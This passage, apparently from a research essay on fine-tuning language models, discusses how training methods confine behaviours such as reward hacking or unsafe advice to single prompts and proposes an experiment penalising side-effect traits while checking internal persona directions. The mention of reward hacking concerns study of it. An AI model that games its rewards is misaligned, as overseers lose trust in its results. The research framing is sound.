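Most of these training methods also confine one behaviour, such as reward hacking or unsafe advice, to one prompt or topic, rather than isolating a trait. To find out whether cooperation can be raised without the side effects that Hunter and colleagues found, researchers would have to penalise changes in the other 23 traits from that study during training, then test the model on questions the penalty didn't cover. They should also check the persona directions inside the model. If those directions moved while the other traits stayed the same, the persona would not be the traits' common cause.
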